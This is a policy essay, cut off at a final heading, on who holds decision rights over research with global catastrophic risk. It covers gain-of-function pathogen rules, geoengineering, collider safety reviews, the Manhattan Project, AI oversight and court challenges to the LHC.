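# Who gets a say over research that could cause a global catastrophe

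## Who decides now, and who bears the risk

Research in a few fields carries a small chance of harm on a global scale. The usual examples are experiments on dangerous pathogens, solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting more sunlight, for instance with particles in the upper atmosphere), some high-energy physics and the most advanced artificial intelligence. A small group decides whether such work goes ahead: the researchers, their institutions, their funders and the government of the country where it happens. People anywhere in the world could die if it went badly wrong, but almost none of them have any say in the decision.

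Researchers, funders and host states hold nearly all the decision rights over this research, while non-participants bear most of the catastrophic tail risk. A *decision right* is the recognised authority to approve, stop or set conditions on a piece of research. The *host state* is the state on whose territory the research happens. A *non-participant* is a person or state that does not conduct, fund or host the research but could be harmed by it. A *catastrophic tail risk* is a small probability of very large harm, here on a global scale.

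### What a host state leaves out of the sum

Suppose a laboratory proposes a project with a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting an outbreak that kills 10 million people. Multiplying the two gives an expected toll of 100 deaths, averaged over all possible outcomes. In 99,999 cases out of 100,000 nobody dies, which makes it easy to treat the risk as zero. If the deaths would fall evenly across the world, a host state with 4% of the world's population (roughly the share of the United States) bears about 4 of the 100 expected deaths.

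Suppose officials in that state expect the project to save 20 of their own citizens, perhaps through a better vaccine, and nobody abroad. If they count only their own people, they weigh 20 lives saved against 4 lost and approve the project. They would refuse it if they also counted deaths abroad, which bring the total lost to 100. The two ways of counting lead to opposite decisions on any project whose benefits all stay at home and are worth between 4 and 100 lives.

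The result depends on where the benefits go. If half of them reach other countries, the host state approves once the total benefit passes 8 lives, which is still far too low a threshold. If the benefits spread as evenly as the deaths, the state gets 4% of each, so even a purely selfish government chooses correctly. The claim that host states approve too much therefore depends on benefits staying closer to home than harms do. That seems right for jobs, patents, prestige and military advantage, but it is less clear for a vaccine used worldwide.

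Institutions smaller than states face the same temptation more strongly, since a university's own people are a tiny fraction of those at risk. In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) note that economic theory predicts more risk-taking than is good for society when the people who decide on an activity do not bear its risks. Their example is the 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, an infection of livestock, at Pirbright in England, which was caused by poorly maintained drainage. Prosecutors could not seek damages because nobody could show that any particular party had been negligent. Governments paid for the slaughter of animals, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food.

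The risk also grows with each approval. A hundred projects like the imaginary one would bring the chance of at least one disaster to about 1 in 1,000, and the expected toll to 10,000 deaths. These odds are invented, and real estimates are disputed. But Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argued in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that even a moderate programme of such work in real laboratories would put many lives at risk, on optimistic assumptions about accidents.

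### The chain of authority

American pathogen research has the most developed approval process of the fields considered here, so it best shows what each step can stop.

The researcher can decline to propose an experiment, or halt one. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which took effect in July, requires lead scientists seeking federal money to attest in writing whether their work could count as dangerous gain-of-function research. *Gain-of-function research* gives an organism new or enhanced traits, and the dispute is about work that could make pathogens more dangerous. A scientist whose project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

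The institution can refuse to submit the proposal, refuse laboratory space or insist on more safeguards. Institutional biosafety committees have done much of this work for decades. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* (Resnik, 2024) says these committees have at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution who represent the local community. The new federal rules add a separate review body at each institution concerned, also with at least five members, but the government only encourages including local people. Resnik doubted that community seats achieve much, because the most important choices, such as whether to fund a dangerous line of work at all, come long before a study reaches the committee.

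Funders can withhold money. A federal review panel now advises the funding agencies on borderline proposals, but the agencies make the decisions. Refusing to fund an experiment stops it only if nobody else will pay for it. The federal government urges institutions that take no federal funds to follow equivalent procedures, but does not require them to.

The host state can go further than any of them, because it can outlaw an experiment no matter who pays for it. The United States has made little use of this power over gain-of-function work, and it acknowledged in the July policy that stopping all such research would take further legislation. A state's ban also does not apply to experiments in other countries.

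Journals decide whether to publish the results only after the experiment is over. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of 127 life sciences journals in which none reported ever refusing a paper on biosecurity grounds.

A *veto* is the right to stop the research without anyone else's agreement. Only the host state has one, and only within its own territory. If a scientist or funder turns down an idea, another can take it up. People not involved in the research have no role in these decisions, except for neighbours, who may get a seat or two on a committee.

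### Pathogens, AI and geoengineering compared

In December 2024 the science magazine Undark tried to identify the people who make decisions about potentially catastrophic research, in an article titled *For Science That Comes With Risks, a Key Question*. Its reporters found a group that was disproportionately White, male and professional. The article is a snapshot, and the reporters called their selection subjective. For pathogens and AI, they looked only at the United States.

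For pathogens, they listed federal officials, a few interested members of Congress and the chairs of ten institutional biosafety committees. Two federal committees with anonymous members made key decisions about which experiments were too dangerous, and spokespeople would not say which senior officials oversaw the committees. The panel that the 2026 policy created must publish an annual report and provide its members' names, which makes the process more open but does not change who decides.

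For AI, the list consisted of the chief executives of Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Google. No federal agency had to approve a system before its release, and the companies' research was subject mainly to voluntary guidelines.

Solar geoengineering had the least oversight of the three. Philanthropies supplied much of the money, two start-up companies were running or planning real-world tests, and no single American agency clearly controlled who could run them. Tracy Hester, an environmental lawyer at the University of Houston, told Undark that the people deciding were "pretty much the people who want to do it" and those working closest to them. Experts also saw no clear way to use existing treaties to stop one country or company from altering the climate alone.

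In all three fields, whoever funded the research had authority over it. Government paid for most pathogen research, and officials oversaw it. Companies paid for AI research, and their executives ran it. In geoengineering, donors and founders had the largest role.

The AI entry is the most out of date. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order on frontier models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, singled out a clause specifying that the order did not authorise any mandatory licensing. That same month the government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. By July, officials were dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to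 frontier AI* (2026).

The government has not published its AI review framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that the companies that had read it were large ones, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A month later Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, could not establish which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The latest steps are agreements between the same parties. On 3 December, officials and six companies set dates for hiring outside auditors and for reviews by board committees (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

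A good deal of authority over AI has moved from companies to a host state within two years. Most of that authority concerns who may use a finished model, and companies still largely decide whether to build one. People in other countries gained nothing from the shift, and for a time in June they lost access to a product whose risks they shared.

### The Manhattan Project

An early case is the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. In 1944 congressional leaders hid $800 million for it in a spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Catie Edmondson, the New York Times reporter who traced the money, said in Statecraft's interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that only seven or eight lawmakers knew.

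*Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) shows how officials handled questions from Congress about the Manhattan Project, which by that February had spent $1.2 billion and employed 120,000 people. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, had told a House subcommittee the total spending but declined to answer several further questions. One congressman, Albert Engel, was threatening to demand an investigation. Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he believed would satisfy Engel for the time being. Patterson had also told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project himself.

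Despite the secrecy, Soviet spies learned of the atomic bomb before most members of Congress did, as Undark noted. The American public heard of it on 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

By then the project had already taken a risk on everyone's behalf. Before the first test, Trinity, some of its physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Baum (2014) recounts in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* that they thought the chance exceptionally small, but their report still ended with a call for further work on the question. The test went ahead in July 1945, and the atmosphere did not ignite. In *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests*, Philippe, Alzner and colleagues (2023) ran historical weather data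 through a model of how particles travel and found that Trinity's fallout reached 46 states within ten days, every contiguous state except Washington and Oregon.

One foreign government, Britain, had a veto over the use of the bomb, though not over the research. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* reproduces the 1943 text in which the United States and Britain promised not to use the bomb against third parties without each other's consent. Britain got this veto as a partner that was pooling its scientists and resources with the Americans, while the third parties had no say in the agreement.

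### Who has no seat

The neighbours of a laboratory are the most visible of the people outside the decision process. Resnik says that, unlike a technician who knows the hazards and takes the job, they have not consented to the risk. He thinks democratic decisions can substitute for that consent, which helps the neighbours because they are at least citizens of the state that decides.

Citizens of other countries cannot vote out the American officials who approve the research, and nothing in the US approval process requires anyone to consult them. In *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis commissioned by the US National Institutes of Health, Selgelid (2016) argued that the acceptability of such research depends partly on whether other countries accept it, and that governments should consult and negotiate with them as far as possible. He treated this as one of eight considerations,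 not as a requirement.

Future people cannot take part in these decisions, so somebody else would have to speak for them. Baum counts every later generation among those with a stake, because a large enough catastrophe would prevent them from existing. Geoengineering could also bind them more directly. Particles put into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet fall out within about five to ten years, so later generations would have to keep replacing them to maintain the cooling. If a war or pandemic interrupted this work, temperatures would rise rapidly.

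The *all-affected principle* holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. That would include all of these people. Philosophers disagree about whether a say must mean a right to refuse, and there are many options between having no say and having that right.

### From information to a veto

| Form of say | What the non-participant gets | What the decider may still do |
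|---|---|---|
| Information | Notice of the work and its risks | Anything |
| Consultation | A chance to object before the decision | Ignore the objections |
| Right to reasons | An answer to the objections | Go ahead after answering |
| Compensation | Payment for harm, or for bearing the risk | Go ahead and pay |
| Vote | A share in a joint decision | Go ahead with enough votes |
| Veto | The power to stop the work alone | Nothing without this holder's agreement |

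Information is the most common of these and the easiest to grant. Since January 2026, for example, California has required large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, as the lawyer Tam noted in *United States*.

Public consultation can leave a decision unchanged. When the US government chose Manhattan, Kansas, for a $1.25 billion high-security laboratory for animal diseases, many residents objected strongly at public meetings because they feared for the region's livestock. Resnik could find no clear effect of their objections beyond delay. Officials had earlier dropped a site in New York after a senator and a congressman opposed it. A *citizens' assembly* is a group chosen by lot to resemble a population, which hears evidence, deliberates and gives a judgment. Unless that judgment is binding, the assembly is still a form of consultation, though a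 more demanding one.

A right to be told the reasons for a decision would at least make it harder to ignore people. Even those with the most at stake often lack this right. For example, the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* criticised the US executive branch's ability to penalise an AI company without publishing its reasoning.

Compensation is hard to place in this ranking. It gives people money but no influence over the decision, and a person might reasonably prefer a good hearing to a small payment. Compensation ranks above the right to be given reasons because a decision-maker who expects to pay has a motive to choose differently.

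The result of a vote can depend heavily on who is allowed to vote. In 2016 the residents of Monroe County, Florida, approved a field trial of genetically modified mosquitoes, which nobody thought posed a global threat. Residents of Key Haven, the neighbourhood in the county where the trial was to happen, voted against it. The company and the local mosquito-control agency went elsewhere, so a small electorate had in effect stopped the trial there. The result also depends on the required majority. A *supermajority* requirement, which sets the share of votes needed above one half, lets a minority block a proposal. If approval needs two-thirds of the vote, any group larger than a third can prevent it, and if approval must be unanimous, any single voter can.

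The choice between compensation and a veto reflects an older distinction in law. Under a *permission rule*, which lawyers call a property rule, nobody may impose a risk unless the people exposed to it agree. House sales work this way, since a buyer needs the owner's consent however much they offer. Under a *payment rule*, which lawyers call a liability rule, people may impose a risk without consent if they pay for the harm. Drivers do not ask pedestrians for permission to use the road, but they or their insurers pay for the injuries they are liable for.

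In the case of the imaginary laboratory, a payment rule that worked perfectly would charge the host state for all 100 expected deaths instead of 4, so the state would turn down the project worth 20 lives and accept one worth 150. A permission rule could stop both, since a single exposed state might refuse even the better project or hold out for a high price. But a payment rule works only if somebody can pay. Farquhar and colleagues point out that many universities insure themselves and lack the assets to cover a catastrophe, and the cost of a global pandemic would be too large even for the firms that insure insurers.

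## The case for leaving the decision to scientists and their funders

Researchers and their funders already make most of these decisions, and the case for letting them continue is serious. They understand the work best, and they can stop an experiment in an afternoon, while a legislature might take years to act. Many people also think freedom of inquiry deserves protection for its own sake, much as freedom of speech does.

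Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave the classic version of this case in his 1962 essay *The Republic of Science*. He compared scientists to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. If each helper took a share of the pieces away to work alone, few would fit together. The helpers do best when they can see one another's progress and respond to each piece that is fitted. He argued that scientists coordinate in the same way by reading each other's results, and that no central planner could do it for them. No scientist can judge more than a small part of science, but each can judge work close to their own, and these areas overlap. Polanyi therefore wanted funders to follow scientists' own opinion of what was promising.

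He also thought nobody could steer research by its uses, because nobody can foresee them. In January 1945 he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were guests on a BBC radio programme when someone asked what practical uses the theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, though the first atomic bomb exploded six months later.

The story can also be used against leaving the decision to scientists, because two very clever people failed to foresee a danger as well as a use. If discoveries are that unpredictable, scientists can't promise that their work is safe any more than a planner can promise that it will be useful. Polanyi was writing about which research deserves support, and his argument is much weaker as a reason to let scientists decide what risks other people should run.

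### Asilomar

The best-known example of scientists governing themselves began in 1974, when a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume.

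The biologists agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and a biological barrier, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They put off the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar guidelines in 1976. Biologists had paused promising work before anyone was known to have been hurt, which few industries have done.

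Most of the people invited were molecular biologists. A few lawyers and some journalists also came, but nobody represented people living near laboratories or the wider public. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda to focus the meeting on laboratory safety. Senator Edward Kennedy later complained that the scientists had been making public policy in private, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon set up its own citizen board.

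No known disaster has come from recombinant DNA since the Asilomar conference. That might be because the rules were good or because the danger was small to begin with, and we can't tell which from the safety record alone. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists will accept delay and expense, but weaker evidence that they would give up a line of research for good, since most participants wanted to get back to work.

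### The cosmic-ray argument

Particle colliders offer a fuller test, because outsiders objected, physicists published their answers and the dispute went to court. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, was built to smash gold nuclei together. Before it opened in 2000, some people feared that it might create a black hole, or tip empty space into a different state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. Physicists worked hardest on a third fear, that the collider might produce *strangelets*, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert any ordinary matter they touched into more strangelets, until they had converted the whole Earth.

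Four physicists reviewed these dangers for the laboratory. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, relied mainly on theory. A strangelet disaster required four separate things to be true, and they thought each unlikely. But they also had an argument from observation, which goes like this:

1. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei, so nature has been running similar collisions for billions of years.
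2. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it. Iron nuclei from space hit iron nuclei on its surface about 60 billion times a second, or roughly 10²⁸ times (a 1 followed by 28 zeros) over its lifetime.
3. The Moon is still there, so the chance of disaster in any one of those collisions must be extremely small.
4. RHIC would produce only about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. If they were just like the Moon's, the whole run would carry a risk of at most about 2 in 10¹⁷.

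RHIC's collisions differ from those on the Moon, however. The lunar figure is for iron at fairly low energies, while RHIC uses gold, which is far rarer in cosmic rays, at much higher energies. A strangelet made on the Moon would also be moving fast and might break up, whereas one made by two beams meeting head-on could be nearly at rest. A team from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, therefore looked at cosmic rays colliding with each other in open space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would have ended up inside new stars and blown them apart, but astronomers see too few exploding stars for that to happen often. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out a gap in this argument too, because a strangelet might last long enough to do harm on Earth but decay before it reached a star.

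The comparison is much stronger for the collapse of empty space. About 10⁴⁷ similar collisions have happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, so the risk from RHIC is at most about 2 in 10³⁶.

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) revived the worry about black holes. Johnson (2017) describes how the reassurances changed in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that, on certain assumptions, the LHC could. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate at once, through a process that theory predicted but nobody had observed. In 2004 a pioneer of that theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned more work.

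In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), Ellis, Giudice and colleagues still expected any black holes to evaporate. But by then CERN also had an argument that would hold even if the black holes didn't evaporate. Cosmic rays would have made the same kind of black holes inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap them, and those stars have survived.

Johnson thinks this history could mean that the physicists were looking for reasons to support an answer they already had. A defender could say that critics raised new objections and physicists found better replies, which is how science is supposed to work. Both readings fit the record. Either way, physicists were very confident in 1999 and 2003, partly for reasons that did not hold up.

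### How small a risk is small enough

The physicist Adrian Kent accepted that the theoretical case for RHIC's safety was good and that the true risk might well be zero, but he objected to what his colleagues called safe. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he multiplied the reviewers' upper limits on the risk by the world's population, then about 6 billion. The CERN team's main limit was 1 in 50 million over ten years, which allows up to 120 expected deaths. The most cautious limit in the Brookhaven review was 1 in 100,000, which allows up to 60,000. Kent thought it clear that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people.

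The first version of the Brookhaven review had said that an even weaker limit, about 1 in 10,000, left "a comfortable margin of error". The physicists removed that phrase after Kent criticised it, and added that they would not try to decide what level of risk was acceptable. But as Kent understood it, the US government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get approval again.

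He took a better standard from British rules on nuclear waste. These allowed no more than a 1 in a million chance per year of an accident that would typically kill about five people, or 0.000005 expected deaths a year. To keep expected deaths that low when 6 billion people are at risk, the yearly chance of disaster must be below about 1 in 10¹⁵. Counting future generations too, he put the limit at around 1 in 10²².

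Some people at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a looser test, under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly 1 in a billion a year. Kent replied that an unavoidable natural danger doesn't entitle anyone to add an avoidable one. He was less sure about benefits. A discovery at RHIC might one day save many lives, and if the chance of that is larger than 1 in 10¹⁵, his limit may be too strict.

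People can dispute his numbers, but I don't expect better physics to settle the dispute, because how many expected deaths an experiment should be allowed to cause is a question about values.

Physicists have no special authority on how much risk is acceptable, but they have sometimes decided it alone. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, reportedly said that he would have called off the first test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that limit would have allowed nearly 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the calculations, later suggested that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head".

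### Why the courts gave no ruling on safety

Several people asked judges to intervene before the LHC reached full power, but none of the courts decided whether the collider was safe. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) describes the early suits, and two higher courts ruled in 2010.

| Court | What the plaintiffs wanted | Why they got no ruling on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss court, 2008 | An order against CERN | A treaty gives CERN immunity |
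| European Court of Human Rights, 2008 | An emergency halt | The court gave no reasons |
| US district court in Hawaii, 2008 | A halt, and a US environmental review | The US role in the LHC was too small |
| US appeals court, 2010 | Reversal of the Hawaii decision | The plaintiff had no standing to sue |
| German Constitutional Court, 2010 | German pressure on CERN to limit the energy | The complaint did not show a possible violation of rights |

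In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the Hawaii case, Judge Helen Gillmor wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but thought it belonged in politics. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the appeals court held that a plaintiff needs a "credible threat of harm" and that Walter Wagner, who had brought the appeal, had offered only speculation. It added that the United States was an observer at CERN and did not control it.

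The German case went furthest into the substance of the complaint. A German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 km from CERN, wanted her government to use its CERN membership to keep the collider at energies that older machines had already reached. In BVerfG (2010), the Constitutional Court set a demanding standard by requiring that the state of science "practically exclude" an apocalyptic outcome. But it left the government to weigh the evidence and allowed it to rely on prevailing expert opinion. The judges reasoned that citizens have to live with the remaining uncertainty because large experiments in basic physics would otherwise hardly be possible. According to a news report, *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), they found the woman "unable to give a coherent account" of how the disaster would happen.

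Each of these grounds is defensible on its own, and judges are poorly placed to settle a dispute about black holes. Together, though, the grounds left people outside physics with no place to bring their objections. To get a hearing, they had to show a credible danger, and most of the experts who could judge whether it was credible belonged to the profession whose experiment was in question.

Courts have the power to act on small risks. Johnson cites a 1946 American case about a coal mine that might have caused a landslide onto a railway. The appeals court said it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Johnson suggests that judges in a case like the LHC's could examine the reviewers for bias, carelessness or shaky theory instead of judging the physics.

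### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Even an honest and careful review can contain a mistake, and for very small risks that possibility can matter more than the risk the review calculates. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the point as a formula, in which the upright bar means "given that":

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

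Suppose a review finds a 1 in a billion chance of disaster, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it does, suppose the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The chance that the review is sound and disaster still happens is about 1 in a billion. The chance that the review is flawed and disaster happens is 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 1,000, or 1 in a million. The total is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times what the review found. With 6.5 billion people alive, expected deaths rise from about 6 to about 6,500.

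A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. The CERN team's strangelet argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to a 0.3% chance of a flaw. The argument did have a gap, because it overlooked that nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed, which makes our survival weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Two researchers, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, pointed this out after RHIC had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was reassuring, at less than 1 in a trillion per year.

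Engineers make mistakes of this sort too. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units exploded during a test because of a simple error in balancing forces, which four engineering reviews had missed.

The formula depends on the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to estimate. If that chance is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in the example falls to about 2 in a billion, and the problem nearly disappears. Jaffe and colleagues had a reason to prefer a low number, since a flaw in the cosmic-ray argument doesn't make dangerous strangelets more likely. That seems right, and it is the best answer to the worry about RHIC. But if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it too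 bold to assume this without a substantial argument.

More arguments can help if they don't all fail together. The 2008 work on black holes offered several, so that the case could still hold if one failed. But the arguments rely on some of the same physics, so multiplying their separate chances of failure would make the case look stronger than it is.

### Whether scientists can judge their own work

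Johnson's most worrying point is that this field has almost no disinterested experts. CERN says half the world's particle physicists come to it for their research, and the rest tend to know physicists who do. CERN's management appointed the five physicists who wrote the 2008 safety review, and Johnson says all five belonged to CERN's theory division. One of them, John Ellis, later told a magazine that such reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion".

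In his defence, Ellis said that the same cosmic-ray argument applied to every new disaster theory, but that the community still had a right to expect CERN to demonstrate that the argument was valid. If the answer really is obvious, there is nothing scandalous about knowing the conclusion in advance.

Another common reply is that physicists live on Earth too, but this gives them less reason for caution than it seems to. Kent compares a 1 in 50 million risk of death to an American's chance of being killed by a shark in a given year. A physicist might sensibly accept that risk for the experiment of a lifetime. Billions of other people would face the same risk and benefit much less, which is the same problem as with the host state.

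Rivalry between laboratories may be a better safeguard. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that a delay at RHIC could well have benefited CERN, yet the CERN team found RHIC safe. But CERN was planning its own heavy-ion collisions and would have faced the same questions, which weakens this evidence.

The strongest reply is that scientists found most of the mistakes. Theorists showed that the LHC might make black holes after all, and Kent, who got the Brookhaven review changed, wrote his paper with financial support from CERN. No court or parliament did anything comparable. This is Polanyi's system of mutual criticism at its best, although some of the criticism came after the experiments had started. Kent's earlier paper *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* proposed a remedy for that, a second team whose job would be to find flaws in the safety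 case. Laboratories could adopt this without giving outsiders any power over the decision.

### Reviews that outsiders cannot check

Mutual criticism works only if critics can see the safety case. Collider physicists published theirs, but the agencies that fund pathogen research keep much of theirs private. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, found in *High Risk Research* (2026) that health agencies had procedures for assessing dangerous experiments and could refuse to fund them, but did not always tell the public how the reviews turned out.

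Some information about risky research is public. Since 2018, NIH has referred four projects on enhanced pathogens to its parent department for review. Three became acceptable after changes, and the fourth received no funding. Other information went only to officials, such as a December 2024 report to the White House on research that others could misuse and the precautions taken. Staff at the Food and Drug Administration told GAO they did not publish such information because they weren't required to. They also said the agency had never turned down a pathogen project because of its risks. Outsiders can't tell whether the proposals were all safe or the reviewers were lenient.

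There are good reasons to keep some details of pathogen research secret, but totals such as the number of projects an agency rejected over risk would reveal little. Officials at two of the agencies supported publishing general information of this kind, and GAO recommended regularly publishing results, precautions and project numbers. The health department neither agreed nor disagreed, but it promised transparency once new federal rules were in place. GAO also found no broad agreement on how far this research had led directly to vaccines or treatments, so its benefits are hard to judge even in hindsight.

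AI companies go further and write their own risk thresholds, which are levels of capability at which they promise extra precautions. The risks from AI are also less remote. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities of disaster people put forward for AI are far from tiny, so it has little bearing on AI to object, as some do, that worrying about tiny probabilities would forbid almost everything.

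One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, said the company's August risk report had understated how much this was happening. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR could make its own estimate of the acceleration because Anthropic had given it internal data. The public saw much less, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

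## The case for leaving the decision to the national government

The case for leaving the decision to national governments is that they can compel people to comply, and voters can remove officials who use that power badly. A government can pass a disclosure law, send inspectors and prosecute people who refuse, while a scientific community can do little more than disapprove. For example, Anthropic chose how much of METR's evidence the public could read, but a government could require a company to disclose more.

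The biologists' pause before Asilomar held because the laboratories capable of the work chose to join it. One ambitious laboratory could have broken it. A government can require every laboratory to comply, at least inside its own borders.

An elected government can also claim to act for the people at risk. Resnik's view that a democratic decision can stand in for the consent of a laboratory's neighbours makes sense only if someone involved in the decision answers to them. The director of the National Institutes of Health explicitly answered to the public in July 2026, when he presented new limits on pathogen research as fulfilling a pledge he had made to Americans at his confirmation hearing (Bhattacharya, 2026, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*). By contrast, the physicists who reviewed the Large Hadron Collider answered to CERN's management.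 Officials can also consult the public. Before drafting a separate policy on everyday laboratory safety, NIH (2026) held six regional listening sessions and met smaller groups around the country. It then took written comments on the draft until 19 October.

Governments also have wider responsibilities than any laboratory or research funder. Ministers have to weigh both the possible vaccines that a funder of virology will notice and the possible weapons that a defence ministry will notice. They can read intelligence that no university committee is allowed to see.

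Elections are a weak check on rare disasters, though. An official who approves ten projects, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever having to answer for one, while the jobs and discoveries may well arrive before the next election. After a pandemic, a politician may instead gain more from banning useful work than from allowing it.

### From the 2014 funding pause to the 2025 order

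American policy on gain-of-function research has changed direction several times in twelve years. In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department issued rules for deciding which proposals to fund. By then, as Klotz and Koblentz noted, the dispute over a set of bird flu experiments had run for six years. The Covid-19 pandemic, and anger about American funding of bat-virus research in Wuhan, led to demands for tighter control. In May 2024 the White House extended special review to more studies, although the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes the new policy as narrower than an earlier proposal. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls,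 gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but regretted how little the government would tell the public about risky projects. A year later, just as the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and told officials to write a new policy.

### The July 2026 policy step by step

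The replacement took more than fourteen months. Officials approved it on 20 July 2026 and published it eight days later. It bars federal agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research and sets up a chain of review for projects that might fall into that category.

The process starts with a written attestation from the lead scientist. Agencies check the attestation on every proposal they are considering for funding, and the federal review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative attestations each year. A scientist who makes a false attestation can lose eligibility for federal life-science money for up to five years. The U.S. government also wants every grant agreement to state that compliance is "material" to payment, a term from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from people who obtain federal money by lying.

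If the project looks borderline, the scientist and the university's institutional review entity write a risk-benefit analysis together. The entity's members must have relevant scientific expertise and no conflicts of interest. Having the scientist help assess an experiment they want to run is sensible in one way, since nobody knows it better, but it means that an optimist helps write the analysis all later reviewers rely on.

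The government only encourages universities to include local people, which may achieve little. Biosafety committees must have community members, but when the University of North Texas Health formed its review entity under earlier rules, it used its biosafety committee without them. UNT Health's *Institutional Review Entity Charter* dates from January 2026, so the university may yet change this.

A proposal that an agency is seriously considering then goes to the independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole federal government. Its members are supposed to cover fields from molecular biology and clinical medicine to ethics, agriculture and law enforcement, and the intelligence agencies can share what they know. The panel should report within 90 days where practicable. It has 30 days for urgent cases, meaning a declared health or farming emergency or a project critical to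 national security.

Calling the panel "independent" overstates its independence, because the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it alongside outside experts. A U.S. government summary calls the panel "public-facing", but the policy does not specify to whom the panel must give its members' names.

The policy does not require the funding agency to follow the panel's recommendation or to publish reasons for rejecting it. The agency is not allowed to fund work that meets the definition of dangerous research, but it makes the final decision on whether a borderline case meets that definition.

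The agencies had until 18 October 2026 to create the panel. By early December they appeared not to have announced the panel or its members, though they may have set it up without publicity. The delay matters to scientists whose work has already stopped, because under NIH's July policy, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused until both the panel and detailed guidance are in place. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue the guidance in one passage and 180 days in another, so that deadline is uncertain. Until both are in place, the pause works much like a ban, and no official has had to justify it for each project.

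### A board with binding power

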